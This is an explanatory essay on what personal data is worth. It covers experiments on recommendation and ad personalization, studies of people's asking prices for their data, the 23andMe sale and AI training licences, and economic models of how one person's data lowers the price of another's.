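*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that viewing on Netflix would fall by 12 percent if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone. The estimate comes from a statistical model built from the viewing records of two million American users, not from switching off personalization. The researchers checked some of the model's predictions against an experiment that varied which kinds of titles Netflix recommended. About 80 percent of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation, but that figure greatly overstates the contribution of personal data, because without personalization people would find many of the same programmes or watch something else.

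The model also predicts that viewing would fall by 4 percent if Netflix went back to matrix factorization, the method it used about ten years earlier. That method learns from viewing histories too. If viewing today is 100, it would be 88 without personalization and 96 with the old method. Assuming both methods use the same records, the histories would add 8 points under the old method and 12 under the current one, so the better algorithm would increase their contribution by half.

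*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence that points to the same conclusion. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept some of about 8.6 million subscribers on an old version of its recommendation system while the rest got every update. The updates increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to the newer algorithms' ability to infer more from the same data. In their account, moderately popular titles gained because Netflix could already match the hits to their audiences, and the most obscure titles still had too few viewers to learn from.

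*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that compared personalized recommendations with a human editor's choices on a news website. The algorithm got more clicks when it had enough data about the reader. The editor did better when there was little data or when there was breaking news. More data about a reader helped the algorithm, but the gains from additional data soon shrank.

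*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Google stays ahead of its rivals because it has more data. The researchers used search logs from Microsoft, which owns Bing, to estimate how much additional data would improve Bing's results. They concluded that giving Microsoft Google's records of queries and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares, and that users' habits and beliefs mattered more. In their model, correcting people's beliefs about Google and Bing and making it effortless to switch would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

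### Why the next user adds so little

Suppose a shop forecasts its daily umbrella sales from the purchase records of *n* customers. Some of its error comes from having a limited sample, and this part shrinks as *n* grows. The rest comes from things that purchase records can't reveal, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. A simple formula for the average squared error is

*a* + *b*/*n*

where *a* is the part that more customers can't remove and *b*/*n* is the part they can. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 1,600, the typical error (the square root of the total) changes as follows:

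| Data | Typical error, in umbrellas |
|---|---|
| 100 customers | 5.0 |
| 1,600 customers | 3.2 |
| 160,000 customers | 3.0 |
| 1,600 customers and a weather forecast that cuts *a* to 4 | 2.2 |

The next customer's record reduces the squared error by about *b*/*n*², so doubling the number of customers cuts the value of the next record to a quarter, an example of diminishing returns. The shop would gain much more from a weather forecast than from the records of another 158,400 customers.

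*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found a similar pattern in Amazon's forecasts of weekly product sales. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history got longer, though by less and less. Having more products in the same category made almost no difference, although in theory it should have helped too. Forecasts also improved over the years for a given amount of data, presumably because Amazon improved its methods. The study compared products rather than running an experiment, and it used sales data, not data about identifiable people. Still, its results suggest that the effect of more data depends on whether it lengthens one product's history or adds more products.

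The kind of data also matters in advertising. Laub, Miller and Skiera's *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* finds that publishers gain the most from an identifier that lets advertisers recognize a user. The user's browsing history, which most people find intrusive, adds only a little more value. A privacy rule that banned the use of browsing histories but allowed identifiers might therefore cost publishers relatively little.

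*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which draws on fieldwork with buyers of data for AI, reports that a buyer with a large collection gains less and less from additional volume. But extra medical records can stay valuable if they cover rare cases, which medical AI often lacks. A hospital that sees many of these cases can supply data with a much higher marginal contribution than one that sends another thousand routine scans.

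### Assistants that know their users

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can now remember things about a user across conversations. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much this kind of knowledge could improve their answers, using votes from Arena, a website where people compare the responses of different models. Choosing the best model for each question, without knowing anything about the user, would win 54 percent of the time against a service that always uses the model with the highest average rating. Taking the user's tastes into account as well would raise this to 65 percent.

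A service could learn much of this quickly. After a user had made 40 comparisons, it would win 60 percent of the time, gaining 6 of the 11 points that full knowledge of the user's tastes would add. These estimates come from a model of people's preferences and assume that tastes stay the same from one question to the next. Converting them to dollars would require knowing whether people pay more, or stay longer, when they like the answers better. The study calls for field experiments with AI companies.

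The first facts about a user also tend to help the most. *Structured Personalization* (2025) describes an assistant that writes much better once it knows one of the user's style preferences, but improves far less when it learns a third or fourth that means nearly the same thing. *LUNAR* (2026), a test of how well language models use records of people's behaviour, found this pattern in the strongest models. The first record gave the largest improvement, and most of the total gain came from combining records of different kinds of activity. A very small model hardly improved however many records it got. A user's data can therefore be worth a good deal to one company and almost nothing to another with a weaker model.

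### What the experiments leave out

The Alibaba experiment lasted one day. Over a year, the loss might grow if customers found the homepage useless and stopped opening the app, or shrink if Alibaba redesigned the homepage around search. Yuan and colleagues warn against generalizing to longer periods for reasons like these. The Meta study followed up on users after six months. In the 2023 version of the results, losing the purchase data raised the cost of a long-term customer by 16 percent, compared with 35 percent for all new customers. So the data still helped in the longer run, but perhaps by less.

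Experiments also leave most of the market unchanged. Suppose an advertiser spends $10 on each of 100 users, and one of them loses her cookies. The advertiser might move $4 of her $10 to the other 99, who are still easy to track. An experiment would show a 40 percent loss of revenue from her, though the advertiser's total spending had not changed. If all 100 lost their cookies, none would be easier to track, and the advertiser might keep spending $10 on each of them or move the money to television. The CMA's *Summary of testing of Google Privacy Sandbox proposals*, from the British competition regulator that oversaw the Chrome test, lists this shift in spending among the test's limitations. The 29 percent loss is therefore a better guide to what one user's cookies are worth to a publisher today than to what would happen if everyone's cookies disappeared.

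A platform can also gain without its users benefiting. Alibaba would lose a sale if a customer failed to find a coat she would have worn for years, but also if another customer avoided an impulse purchase he would have regretted. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what personalization is worth to Netflix's users, although they expect that people who keep their subscriptions are generally better off. Wernerfelt and colleagues say they can't determine from their results whether off-site data benefits society, because they didn't measure Meta's profits or how much people value their privacy.

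Many of these researchers worked for the companies they studied. Everyone who wrote up the 2026 Netflix experiment worked at Netflix during the project. Two of the four researchers who wrote the Meta study worked at Meta when they wrote the 2022 draft, and one of those who wrote the Alibaba search study worked at Alibaba. Random assignment makes it hard to fake a result by choosing convenient customers, but a company can still decide which experiments to run and which to publish. Companies facing new privacy laws have an interest in showing that personal data is valuable.

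The Chrome test is unusual because outsiders could analyse it too. Google (2024) reported that its Privacy Sandbox tools, along with other measures, "can help publishers improve their monetization". According to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*, the CMA found that publishers earned around 30 percent less per ad view without third-party cookies, even with the tools available. Gu and colleagues found that the tools recovered about 4 percent of the loss. They had no stake in Privacy Sandbox, but an advertising management firm supplied their data and the Center for Industry Self-Regulation provided funding.

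## What people ask for their data and what buyers pay

Alibaba could withhold personal data from its algorithm to measure what the data contributed. Ana's asking price of $50 is harder to observe, because researchers have to ask her for it or make her a real offer and see whether she accepts. Market prices are also hard to determine, even though somebody has paid them, because companies rarely publish them and often buy other things in the same deal.

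### How to find out an asking price

The cheapest method is a survey question, such as "What is the least you would accept for a year of your shopping history?" Ana gets no money no matter what she answers, so she loses nothing by saying $50 when she would take $5. If she treats the question as the start of a negotiation, she has a reason to name a high price.

Economists try to remove a seller's reason to misstate her minimum price by making the sale real and separating her answer from the amount she receives. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, introduced in 1964, she states her minimum and the researcher then draws a price at random. She sells at that price if it is at least her stated minimum, and otherwise keeps her data. If she would really take $5 but says $8, and the draw is $7, she misses a sale she wanted. If she says $3 and the draw is $4, she has to sell for less than she wanted.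 Her answer never changes the price drawn, so her best answer is $5.

A second-price auction has the same property, because the lowest bidder sells for the second-lowest bid. Acquisti and colleagues mention an earlier study that used one to find out how much people would want to be paid to reveal their height or weight.

Other experiments offer different people different amounts and count how many accept, instead of asking them to name a price. If 40 people in 100 accept $1 and 60 in a similar group accept $2, about 20 in 100 have an asking price between $1 and $2. The experiment reveals little about the 40 who refused $2. They might have wanted $3 or $3,000.

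### The gift cards

Acquisti and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. They gave 349 women gift cards for filling in a decoy survey. Each woman got either a $10 card that kept her purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked them to her name. Some were given one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

| What the shopper faced | Ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
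|---|---|
| Has the $10 anonymous card, may swap | 52.1% |
| Chooses, with the anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chooses, with the anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Has the $12 identified card, may swap | 9.7% |

Everyone in the table had the same two options. But those in the first row had to sell their privacy for $2, and those in the last row had to buy it for $2. Over half of the first group had an asking price of at least $2, while fewer than a tenth of the last group had a willingness to pay that high. (The shoppers did understand the cards. When the anonymous card was also the one worth $12, almost all of a further group chose it.)

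To express the gap as a ratio, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose privacy valued it at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. The average asking price is then $1.04 and the average willingness to pay is 19 cents, a ratio of about 5.5, compared with an average ratio of 2.9 for ordinary goods. The result depends heavily on the assumption, since a shopper who would have refused $500 counts the same as one who would have refused only $2.01.

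### Five dollars to keep it, eighty to give it up

The gap can be much larger in surveys. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it, 16 times as much. People also asked for more when reminded that the data included health information. The survey involved no real sales, so people may have asked for more than they would actually accept. But the gap also appears in experiments with small sums, including one in *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007).

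The usual explanation for the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. People selling their privacy focus on losing it, while people buying privacy focus on losing the money. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to Acquisti and colleagues. Sellers may name a high price to show that their dignity is not for sale, and buyers may name a low one because they object to having to pay for full privacy.

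The value people put on their data depends on who they think is entitled to it. If the law gives Ana the right to keep her history private, a company that wants it has to meet her asking price. She has to pay for privacy if the company has the legal right to collect her history, and a study of what she would pay will make her look as if she hardly cares.

### What the buyer does with the data

Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, divides the asking price into two parts. The intrinsic part is a plain taste for privacy, such as finding it creepy that a thermostat knows when one is at home. The instrumental part is the money a person expects to lose once the buyer has seen the data. A reckless driver who lets an insurer track her car may pay a higher premium, for example, while a careful driver may get a discount. If *c* is the intrinsic part, *L* the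 expected loss and *P* the payment on offer, a person shares her data when

*P* > *c* + *L*

For the careful driver *L* is negative, so she might share her data for nothing.

To measure the two parts separately, Lin first had people answer a market research survey that included questions about their age, income, family and plans to buy gadgets. They learned only afterwards that a (fictitious) smartwatch company wanted the answers, and that they could decide item by item what to share. Each item they shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, worth about 33 cents on average. For some participants the payment was the same whatever the answers revealed, so only the intrinsic part could affect what they shared. Others would get more if their answers made them look like good customers, with a high income and plans to buy a device, and less if they did not.

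| Item | Shared it for nothing | Shared it when paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 70% |
| Age | 47% | 68% |
| Income | 36% | 56% |
| Facts about their children | 29% | 53% |

When the payment was flat, half the participants would reveal their gender for free, while 44 percent kept their income private even when sharing it would have earned them something. From choices like these among 2,583 people, Lin estimated average intrinsic values between 14 cents and $2.37 per item. The 5 percent who valued privacy most wanted at least $2.19 to $5.08, depending on the item.

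A company that wanted data from as many people as possible could buy from those who ask for the least. But those people aren't typical, because in Lin's data the people who valued privacy more tended to be richer and better educated. A representative sample might cost up to $29.72 for each person's set of demographic facts. Lin's participants belonged to a paid survey panel, and such people may well mind sharing their data less than the average person does.

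The instrumental part changed with the incentives roughly as it should have. When the rules were in plain language, participants' expected gains and losses matched the actual payments fairly well. So asking prices can differ between two studies because people are responding sensibly to different buyers.

People also care whether the buyer can profit by reselling their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes an experiment in which 1,188 people took a personality test and could then sell the results, with their names attached, to a stranger in the same study. They could accept or refuse each of five prices from 1 cent to $2.99. If one stranger would see the results, 21 percent refused every price, and if 30 strangers would see them, 29 percent did. But if a single stranger could also resell the results for money, about 40 percent refused. The paper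 therefore rules out simple embarrassment as the main reason, since fewer participants refused when 30 people would see their results than when one person could resell them. Participants still willing to sell to a reseller asked for 39 cents more on average.

Each participant saw several versions of the offer, which made the differences easy to notice. In the first round, when participants had no other version to compare, the chance of resale still led more people to refuse, but it made no clear difference to the prices asked by those who accepted. Many people seem not to think about resale until someone points it out. Ana might well ask for more than $50 if she learned about the data broker.

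### Cash, e-books and anchors

The consumer researchers Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters compared the prices people ask for their data in cash and in goods. In one of the 11 experiments they summarize in INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*, people said how much cash they would want for three hours of their location data. They also said how much of a good, such as film rentals or petrol, they would accept instead, and how much cash those goods were worth to them. Kaye, in *How do consumers value their data?*, gives the example of a person who would accept 12 Kindle e-books for the data and values them at $37, but wants $57 in cash for the same data. These answers are inconsistent, because if the data is worth as much to her as the e-books, and the e-books are worth $37, she should accept $37 for the data.

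The pattern held for ten types of data, including browsing history and a saliva sample, but not for labour, for which people asked for about the same value in cash as in goods. Tomaino and colleagues think this is because workers know roughly what an hour of work pays, while hardly anyone knows what an hour of location data sells for. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the market price of three hours of location data was $51.50, and the difference between cash and goods disappeared.

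The researchers suggest that platforms may be underpaying people by bartering services for data, because people demand less for their data in a barter than in a sale. That is possible, but the experiments show only that the two prices are inconsistent, not that the higher one is correct. Announcing a market price might make people's demands more consistent without making them better off, since a company could announce a low price.

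The range of prices people see has a large effect on how much they ask for their data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users what they would want for sharing various kinds of data with researchers and advertisers. Half saw a list of prices from $0 to $50 and half a list from $50 to $100, though everyone could then type in a different figure. The lower price list reduced asking prices by 37 to 53 percent. Having to opt out of sharing, rather than opt in, reduced them by 14 to 22 percent. But the lower price list also annoyed some people, and the share who named an extremely high price or refused to sell at all rose from 15.5 to 21.2 percent.

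The average asking price for one kind of Facebook data was $63.90, but this counts the participants who wanted more than $100, about a fifth of the total, as if they had wanted exactly $100. If they had each wanted $1,000, the average would have been $244. A median is safer here because it doesn't depend on how large the largest answers are. In an early draft, Acquisti and colleagues found that valuations bunched near zero and at the top of the range, so an average may not describe anyone's valuation.

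### Do people have a stable price at all?

Some economists argue that if shoppers give up their data for a small discount, their privacy is worth no more than that to them. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best-known evidence in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*. They studied thousands of MIT students signing up for a digital wallet. Students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data for small incentives. A small incentive also sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy, although that incentive was for their friends' data, not their own. The students' choice of wallet depended partly on the order in which the options appeared, and giving them more information about privacy did not bring their choices closer to their stated views.

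The same results can support the opposite conclusion, because a choice of wallet that can change with the order of a list is weak evidence of how much privacy a student wants. Acquisti and colleagues make this argument about the gift cards. A researcher who always offered the $12 card first would have reported that shoppers were indifferent to privacy, while one who always offered the $10 card first would have reported that half of them cared.

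Other people won't name a price at all. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* reports high rates of refusal, even among people who had chosen to see the price on offer, and giving them a share of the profits didn't make them more willing to sell. They may see personal data as something that shouldn't be sold, like a vote. Leaving them out of a study makes the average asking price look too low, but including them means researchers have to make up a price for them.

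A more direct test looks for contradictions in people's choices. Broadly, someone with stable preferences should not choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Lee and Weber had people divide their privacy between two kinds of personal information under various terms, and checked their choices for such contradictions. In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, they report that 63 percent of participants chose consistently, about the same share as in studies of other goods.

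People may know which information they would rather keep private but still have trouble putting a dollar value on it. The other studies fit this explanation fairly well. Lin's participants were most reluctant to share facts about their children and their income, whether or not they were paid, and the Facebook users valued their list of friends more than their posts. Such rankings are a reasonable way to decide which data needs the most protection, but the dollar amounts are much less dependable. A regulator who valued someone's Facebook data at $63.90 would be using a figure that depends partly on which list of prices the researchers printed.

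### The newest studies

Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) got much lower figures in a study of 2,500 American users of the social network X. About 64 percent priced their data between 25 cents and $2. Neither the buyer's identity nor the inclusion of a privacy safeguard made a significant difference to their willingness to sell. The study never collected the data, so the users had less reason to think hard about the consequences. Posts on X are also mostly public already.

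Some people will give away their data for free if they approve of the purpose. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) asked Swiss residents whether they would donate their chatbot queries to an open-source AI for public use. Many considered anonymized queries hardly personal and described donating them as a contribution to the public good. Unlike in the Facebook study, the design of the consent screen made little difference, probably because these residents already trusted the people asking.

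Researchers are now extending the method to data that AI companies want. *Pilot – Valuing Voice*, a trial planned for July 2026, will use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much people want to be paid to record their voice, and whether they want more if the recording may be used to train a voice generator. In *Health Data Sharing in the Age of AI* (2026), Korean adults give their minimum price for five types of health data, and some of them are first told about the benefits or risks of AI.

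### Companies that pay people

People rarely sell their data for a visible sum of money. Nielsen is one buyer, and its competitor comScore gives panellists a bundle of products for letting it monitor what they do online.

IPdigIT's *Putting a price on privacy* (2014) describes an AT&T internet service that cost $70 a month if customers let the company monitor their browsing and $99 if they didn't. AT&T was in effect paying customers $29 a month, or $348 a year, for their browsing data. The data was not necessarily worth that much to AT&T, because it may have set the difference high to discourage people from choosing the private version.

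The $29 falls between Winegar and Sunstein's two medians. Most customers should refuse monitoring if they regard $99 as the normal price and the $29 as payment for being monitored, because they would want $80. But if they regard $70 as the normal price and privacy as an extra, most should accept monitoring, because they would pay only $5 to avoid it. So we could infer little about what privacy was worth to customers from the number who accepted, unless we also knew which price they took as their starting point.

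### The sale of 23andMe

Sales of data between companies are usually private. Acquisti and colleagues point out that most consumers take no part when brokers and credit bureaus trade data, and often don't know it happens. In a bankruptcy, however, the court makes much of the deal public.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the DNA data of millions of customers on its servers. The biotech company Regeneron was going to buy it for $256 million, until TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, outbid it in a final round. Wojcicki had co-founded 23andMe and run it until that March. 23andMe (2025) announced an agreement to sell to the nonprofit for $305 million.

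OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) puts the number of customers at more than 15 million, which makes the price about $20 per customer. That figure is sensitive to whom we count:

| Sum of money | Divided by | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid, $305 million | 15 million customers | $20 |
| Winning bid, $305 million | the 80 percent who agreed to research, 12 million | $25 |
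| Regeneron's bid, $256 million | 15 million customers | $17 |
| 23andMe's earlier valuation, $6 billion | 15 million customers | $400 |

The last row shows why it is risky to treat any of these figures as the price of a genome. Fortune (2025) reports that 23andMe had once been worth $6 billion. Its value fell 95 percent before the sale because investors lost faith in the business, not because its customers' DNA became less informative.

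TTAM bought that business too. The June agreement covered the testing service, the research division and Lemonaid Health, an online medical service. 23andMe's *TTAM Research Institute, A Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation, Completes The Acquisition* (2025) names only the first two, but those include a brand, a working laboratory service and customers who might buy something else. If those things had a positive value, the price of the DNA data alone would be lower than $20, but we don't know by how much.

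The buyer also had limited control of the data. According to the Utah Attorney General's *23andMe Consumer Advisory*, the data had to stay in place under the same privacy policies, and customers could permanently delete theirs at any time. The judge described the deal as a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense". A buyer free to copy the database and use it without restrictions might have paid more.

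23andMe was the seller, and its customers received nothing for their data. Part of the money from the sale was to help pay the claims of 7 million people affected by a security breach in 2023, but that was compensation for a failure to protect the data. Around 1.9 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data after it filed for bankruptcy. Nobody offered them money to stay, so we can't tell whether $20 would have changed their minds.

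### Licences for AI training

A seller who licenses data keeps it. In Google's $60 million-a-year deal with Reddit, the seller is Reddit, not the people who wrote the posts. If 100 million people had written them, an equal split would give each person 60 cents a year. But their contributions differ widely, since some have written thousands of useful answers and others a single joke.

The 60 cents also comes from only one buyer. Because data is nonrival, Reddit can license the same posts to other AI companies, which would raise its total revenue per writer. 23andMe's database, by contrast, changed owners once, so the single price had to account for everything TTAM hoped to earn from future uses.

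### The figures side by side

| Data | Who sells it | What the figure is | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in general (Winegar and Sunstein) | The person, in a survey | Median asking price | 960 a year |
| The same data | Nobody; the person pays to keep it | Median willingness to pay | 60 a year |
| One kind of Facebook data (Lin and Strulov-Shlain) | The person | Average asking price, capped at $100 | 63.90 once |
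| One demographic fact (Lin) | The person | Average asking price, intrinsic part | 0.14 to 2.37 once |
| Browsing records (AT&T) | The person | Discount on a bill | 348 a year |
| DNA data, with the business around it (23andMe) | The company | Sale price | 20 once |
| Reddit posts | The company | Licence fee, if 100 million people wrote them | 0.60 a year |

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a one-time payment of $20 is worth the same as $1 a year forever. By that measure, the median American in Winegar and Sunstein's survey wanted almost a thousand times as much for access to personal data as TTAM paid per 23andMe customer. The comparison is rough, because the survey wasn't about DNA and respondents didn't have to act on their answers. But even if they would accept a tenth of what they asked, that would still be far more than TTAM paid.

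It would be easy to conclude that companies are cheating people out of nearly everything their data is worth. The gap alone doesn't show this. Suppose an app would earn $5 from each of 100 people's histories. Sixty of them would sell for $1, and the other 40 want $500. The app offers everyone $1, so it buys 60 histories and the other 40 people keep theirs. The average asking price is $200.60 and the market price is $1, but everyone who sold got what they asked for. The 40 who refused were not underpaid, because they didn't sell anything. (The 60 might still have a complaint, since the app makes $4 on each of them, but that depends on what their data contributes and not on what the other 40 wanted.)

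Suppose the app instead takes all 100 histories without asking and sends everyone $1. The average asking price and the market price are the same as before, but 40 people have each lost something they valued at $500 and received $1 for it.

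## Why one person's data lowers the price of another's

The app that took everyone's history and sent out $1 never asked for permission, but a company can also get data for very little when it asks and everyone agrees. This is because each person who sells reveals something about people who haven't. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this data externality lowers prices even when people care deeply about privacy. They wrote it partly to answer the common view that people who give their data away must not value it much.

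Similar people's data is correlated, so one person's data also reveals something about others like her. In this argument, the platform makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer and pays the least she would accept. That amount covers only the privacy she still has to lose, because refusing wouldn't erase what the platform has already learned about her from others' data. Each sale by someone like her therefore lowers her price.

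### Ana and Ben

Suppose the shopping app wants to predict how much Ana will spend on camping gear next year. Without any data on her or people like her, its best guess is the average, and its expected squared error is 1 in some convenient unit. Acemoglu and colleagues define leaked information as the fall in this squared error:

leaked information = σ² − expected squared error of the platform's best guess

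Here σ² is the variance of the quantity across people and equals 1 in this example. A leak of 0 means the app has learned nothing about Ana, and a leak of 1 means it can determine her spending exactly.

Ana's history shows her future spending plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. Half of the variation in such histories is noise, so the app's best guess is only half as far from the average as her history is. This cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.50, so her own data leaks 0.50.

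Ben's spending has a correlation of 0.9 with Ana's. If only Ben sells his history, the app can still use it to predict Ana's spending, which reduces the error in its prediction by 0.9²/2 = 0.405, to 0.595. If Ana then sells her history too, the error falls by only another 0.22.

In general, if *R* is the error that remains after everyone else's sales, a person's own data removes *R*²/(*R* + 1) of it, and her price is

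*p* = *v* × *R*²/(*R* + 1)

where *v* is the money she would want for each unit of leaked information. Suppose Ana would want $100 to let the app know her spending exactly. She would then sell her history for $50 if Ben kept his, but for $22.20 if he had sold. Her dislike of being known is the same in both cases, but an economist who saw only the prices might think it had fallen by more than half.

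If Ben feels as Ana does, his price falls too. The app can then buy both histories for $44.40, less than the $50 it would pay for one alone. Two histories cost less than one whenever the correlation is above about 0.85. If knowing either person's spending exactly would earn the app $100, the two histories together have a contribution value of $125.40, and their market price is about a third of that.

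Acemoglu and colleagues introduce the idea with a more extreme pair of users, who are almost identical and whose data has no noise. The platform would gain 1 from knowing either user. The first user values his privacy at 1/2, so he always sells. His data reveals almost everything about the second user, so she sells for a price close to zero however much she values her privacy. Her data also reveals almost everything about him, so his price falls to nearly zero as well.

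### When the sales do harm

A sale of data can create more value than it destroys even when the price is low. If Ana and Ben would each want only $50 to be known exactly, and the app would gain $100, then the app should have their data. The externality cuts what each of them receives from $25 to $11.10, which shifts money from them to the app.

Now suppose they would each want $200. The app's gain is smaller than their loss, so neither history should change hands, but the app buys both anyway for $44.40 each:

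| | The app | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +$125.40 | −$250.80 |
| Payments | −$88.80 | +$88.80 |
| Net result | +$36.60 | −$162.00 |

Closing the market would make the three of them $125.40 better off in total. Ana can't achieve this by refusing to sell on her own. She would still lose $81 worth of privacy through Ben's data and get no money for it.

More generally, the market is efficient if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values their information have data unrelated to anyone else's. It can fail if their data is related to that of people who sell readily. It can also fail if their data is related only to one another's and they place a moderately high value on privacy, as Ana and Ben do at $200.

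Even weak correlations can make the harm exceed the benefit. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, two groups each have ten people, and the correlation is 0.05 between any two members of the same group and 0.1 between members of different groups. Each person in the first group would want $90 to be known exactly, and each person in the second would want $300. The first group always sells. By the paper's formulas, the information about them creates a net gain of at most $51. But their data also reveals information about the second group, whose loss exceeds the platform's gain from that information by at least $82. Society would be better off without this market, even if everyone in the second group refused to sell.

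Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, reach a similar conclusion about an app that collects data from its users. In their model, consumers understand exactly what they are agreeing to. But people who don't use the app also lose some privacy, which makes staying away less attractive.

An example with round numbers shows how this can go wrong in their model. Suppose the values people place on the app are spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the company earns $10 from each user's data. Each user loses privacy worth $20 times the share of the population that uses the app, and each non-user loses half as much. The company profits most by making the app free, and half the population joins. Each user then loses $10 of privacy, and each non-user loses $5. Nobody values the app at more than $10, so nobody is better off than if it had never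 existed. But someone who values it at $7 still joins, because she would be $3 worse off as a user and $5 worse off as a non-user.

The best outcome, counting the company's profit, would be for a third of the population to join. The company serves too many customers, whereas monopolists usually serve too few because they charge too much. Choi and colleagues therefore doubt that better privacy notices would solve the problem. Requiring explicit consent for sensitive data may not solve it either if the company can offer a discount to those who agree.

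Refusing to share data can itself reveal information about a person. Some car insurers offer a discount to drivers who install a device that tracks how they drive. If careful drivers are the first to accept, the insurer can infer that the rest are less careful and charge them more. A driver who refuses the device to protect her privacy then pays more for insurance, even though the insurer has collected no data on her driving.

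### How much other people reveal

If people's data were only weakly related, the effect on prices would be much smaller. The price formula shows by how much. Suppose Ana again values her privacy at $100, and that she and all the other sellers have the same correlation with one another:

| Others who have sold | Ana's price, correlation 0.9 | Ana's price, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
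| 1 | $22.20 | $46.65 |
| 10 | $3.27 | $36.15 |
| 100 | $1.11 | $29.88 |

With a correlation of 0.3, even a million other sellers couldn't push Ana's price below about $28.80, because their data reveals only what she has in common with them. The argument is therefore strongest for data that very similar people can supply instead, and weaker for data about a person's unusual habits.

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimated how accurately a perfect algorithm could predict what a person writes on a social platform. Friends' posts alone provided about 95 percent of the possible accuracy. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), gives the limits as 60.8 percent with only friends' posts and 64.0 percent with the person's own posts added. The price of a person's data depends on what it adds to the prediction,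 which in this case is about three percentage points.

Other people's location data can also help predict where a person will go. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, studied records from three services where people report their location, as well as mobile phone records from Rio de Janeiro. The histories of ten friends could predict a person's next location with 80 to 100 percent of the accuracy of the person's own history. Strangers who visited the same places at similar times were less informative individually, but together they could provide up to 85 percent of the predictability in the person's own history.

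One friend's location history reveals much less about a person than the histories of ten friends. On Weeplaces, one of the services, a perfect algorithm could predict a person's next location about 47 percent of the time from their own history, but only about 17 percent of the time from the history of the friend whose visits most often coincided with theirs. So there is probably no single friend like Ben whose data could substitute for Ana's. The sample also favours people who are easy to study, since the comparison of ten friends with ten strangers includes only people who had at least ten of each. On Weeplaces, only 199 of almost 16,000 people met that requirement.

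These percentages are upper limits on what an algorithm could predict, and none of the studies observed a price. The studies support the premise that other people's data reveals a lot about a person, but they don't show that sellers or buyers respond to this.

DNA is a clearer case because relatives share so much of it. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that DNA tests from 2 percent of a population would be enough to identify nearly everyone else. A 23andMe customer who agrees to share genetic data therefore reveals information about cousins who never bought a test.

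People can also hand over their friends' records directly. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used an app that collected data about its users' Facebook friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* estimates that 270,000 installations were enough to observe 68 million American profiles, or about 250 per installation. Because the app could read the friends' profiles, it didn't need correlations to learn about them. A rule against copying friends' profiles would stop this, but companies could still make inferences about people who resemble their users.

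### When data is worth more together

Ana's price falls because her history and Ben's are substitutes. Some data is complementary, meaning that each part is more useful when the data buyer has the others. *The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) gives the example of a platform that wants to know whether a product suits a customer. There are two kinds of product and two kinds of customer, and each kind of customer likes a different kind of product. If all four combinations are equally likely, the platform learns nothing about the match from the seller's data or the customer's data alone and needs both.

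Suppose knowing the match is worth $12 to the platform and costs the buyer and the seller $5 each in lost privacy. If the platform already has the seller's data, the buyer's data still reveals everything the buyer wanted to hide, so the platform has to pay the buyer the full $5. The same is true for the seller, so the platform pays $10 in total and keeps $2. But if either person's data revealed the match by itself, the platform could buy both people's data for nothing and keep the whole $12, while the buyer and the seller each lost $5.

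Pieces of data can be substitutes or complements. Ten thousand routine medical scans may be close substitutes, while a patient's genome and her medical history may be much more informative together than apart. The price-depressing effect should therefore be stronger for the scans.

### When other people's data helps

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people either dislike being known or don't mind it. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, consumers can also learn from one another's data. An intermediary buys data from consumers about how much they want a product. It shares the data with all the consumers, who use it to decide how much to buy, and sells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. Other people's data can help a consumer make better choices, but can also help the producer charge her more.

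The intermediary's payment to each consumer is

*m* = 3/8 × [*G*(everyone's data) − *G*(everyone's data except hers)]

where *G* is the share of the variation in willingness to pay that the data explains. As in the other model, she gets paid only for what her own data adds. But here this can prevent a useful trade as well as encourage a harmful one.

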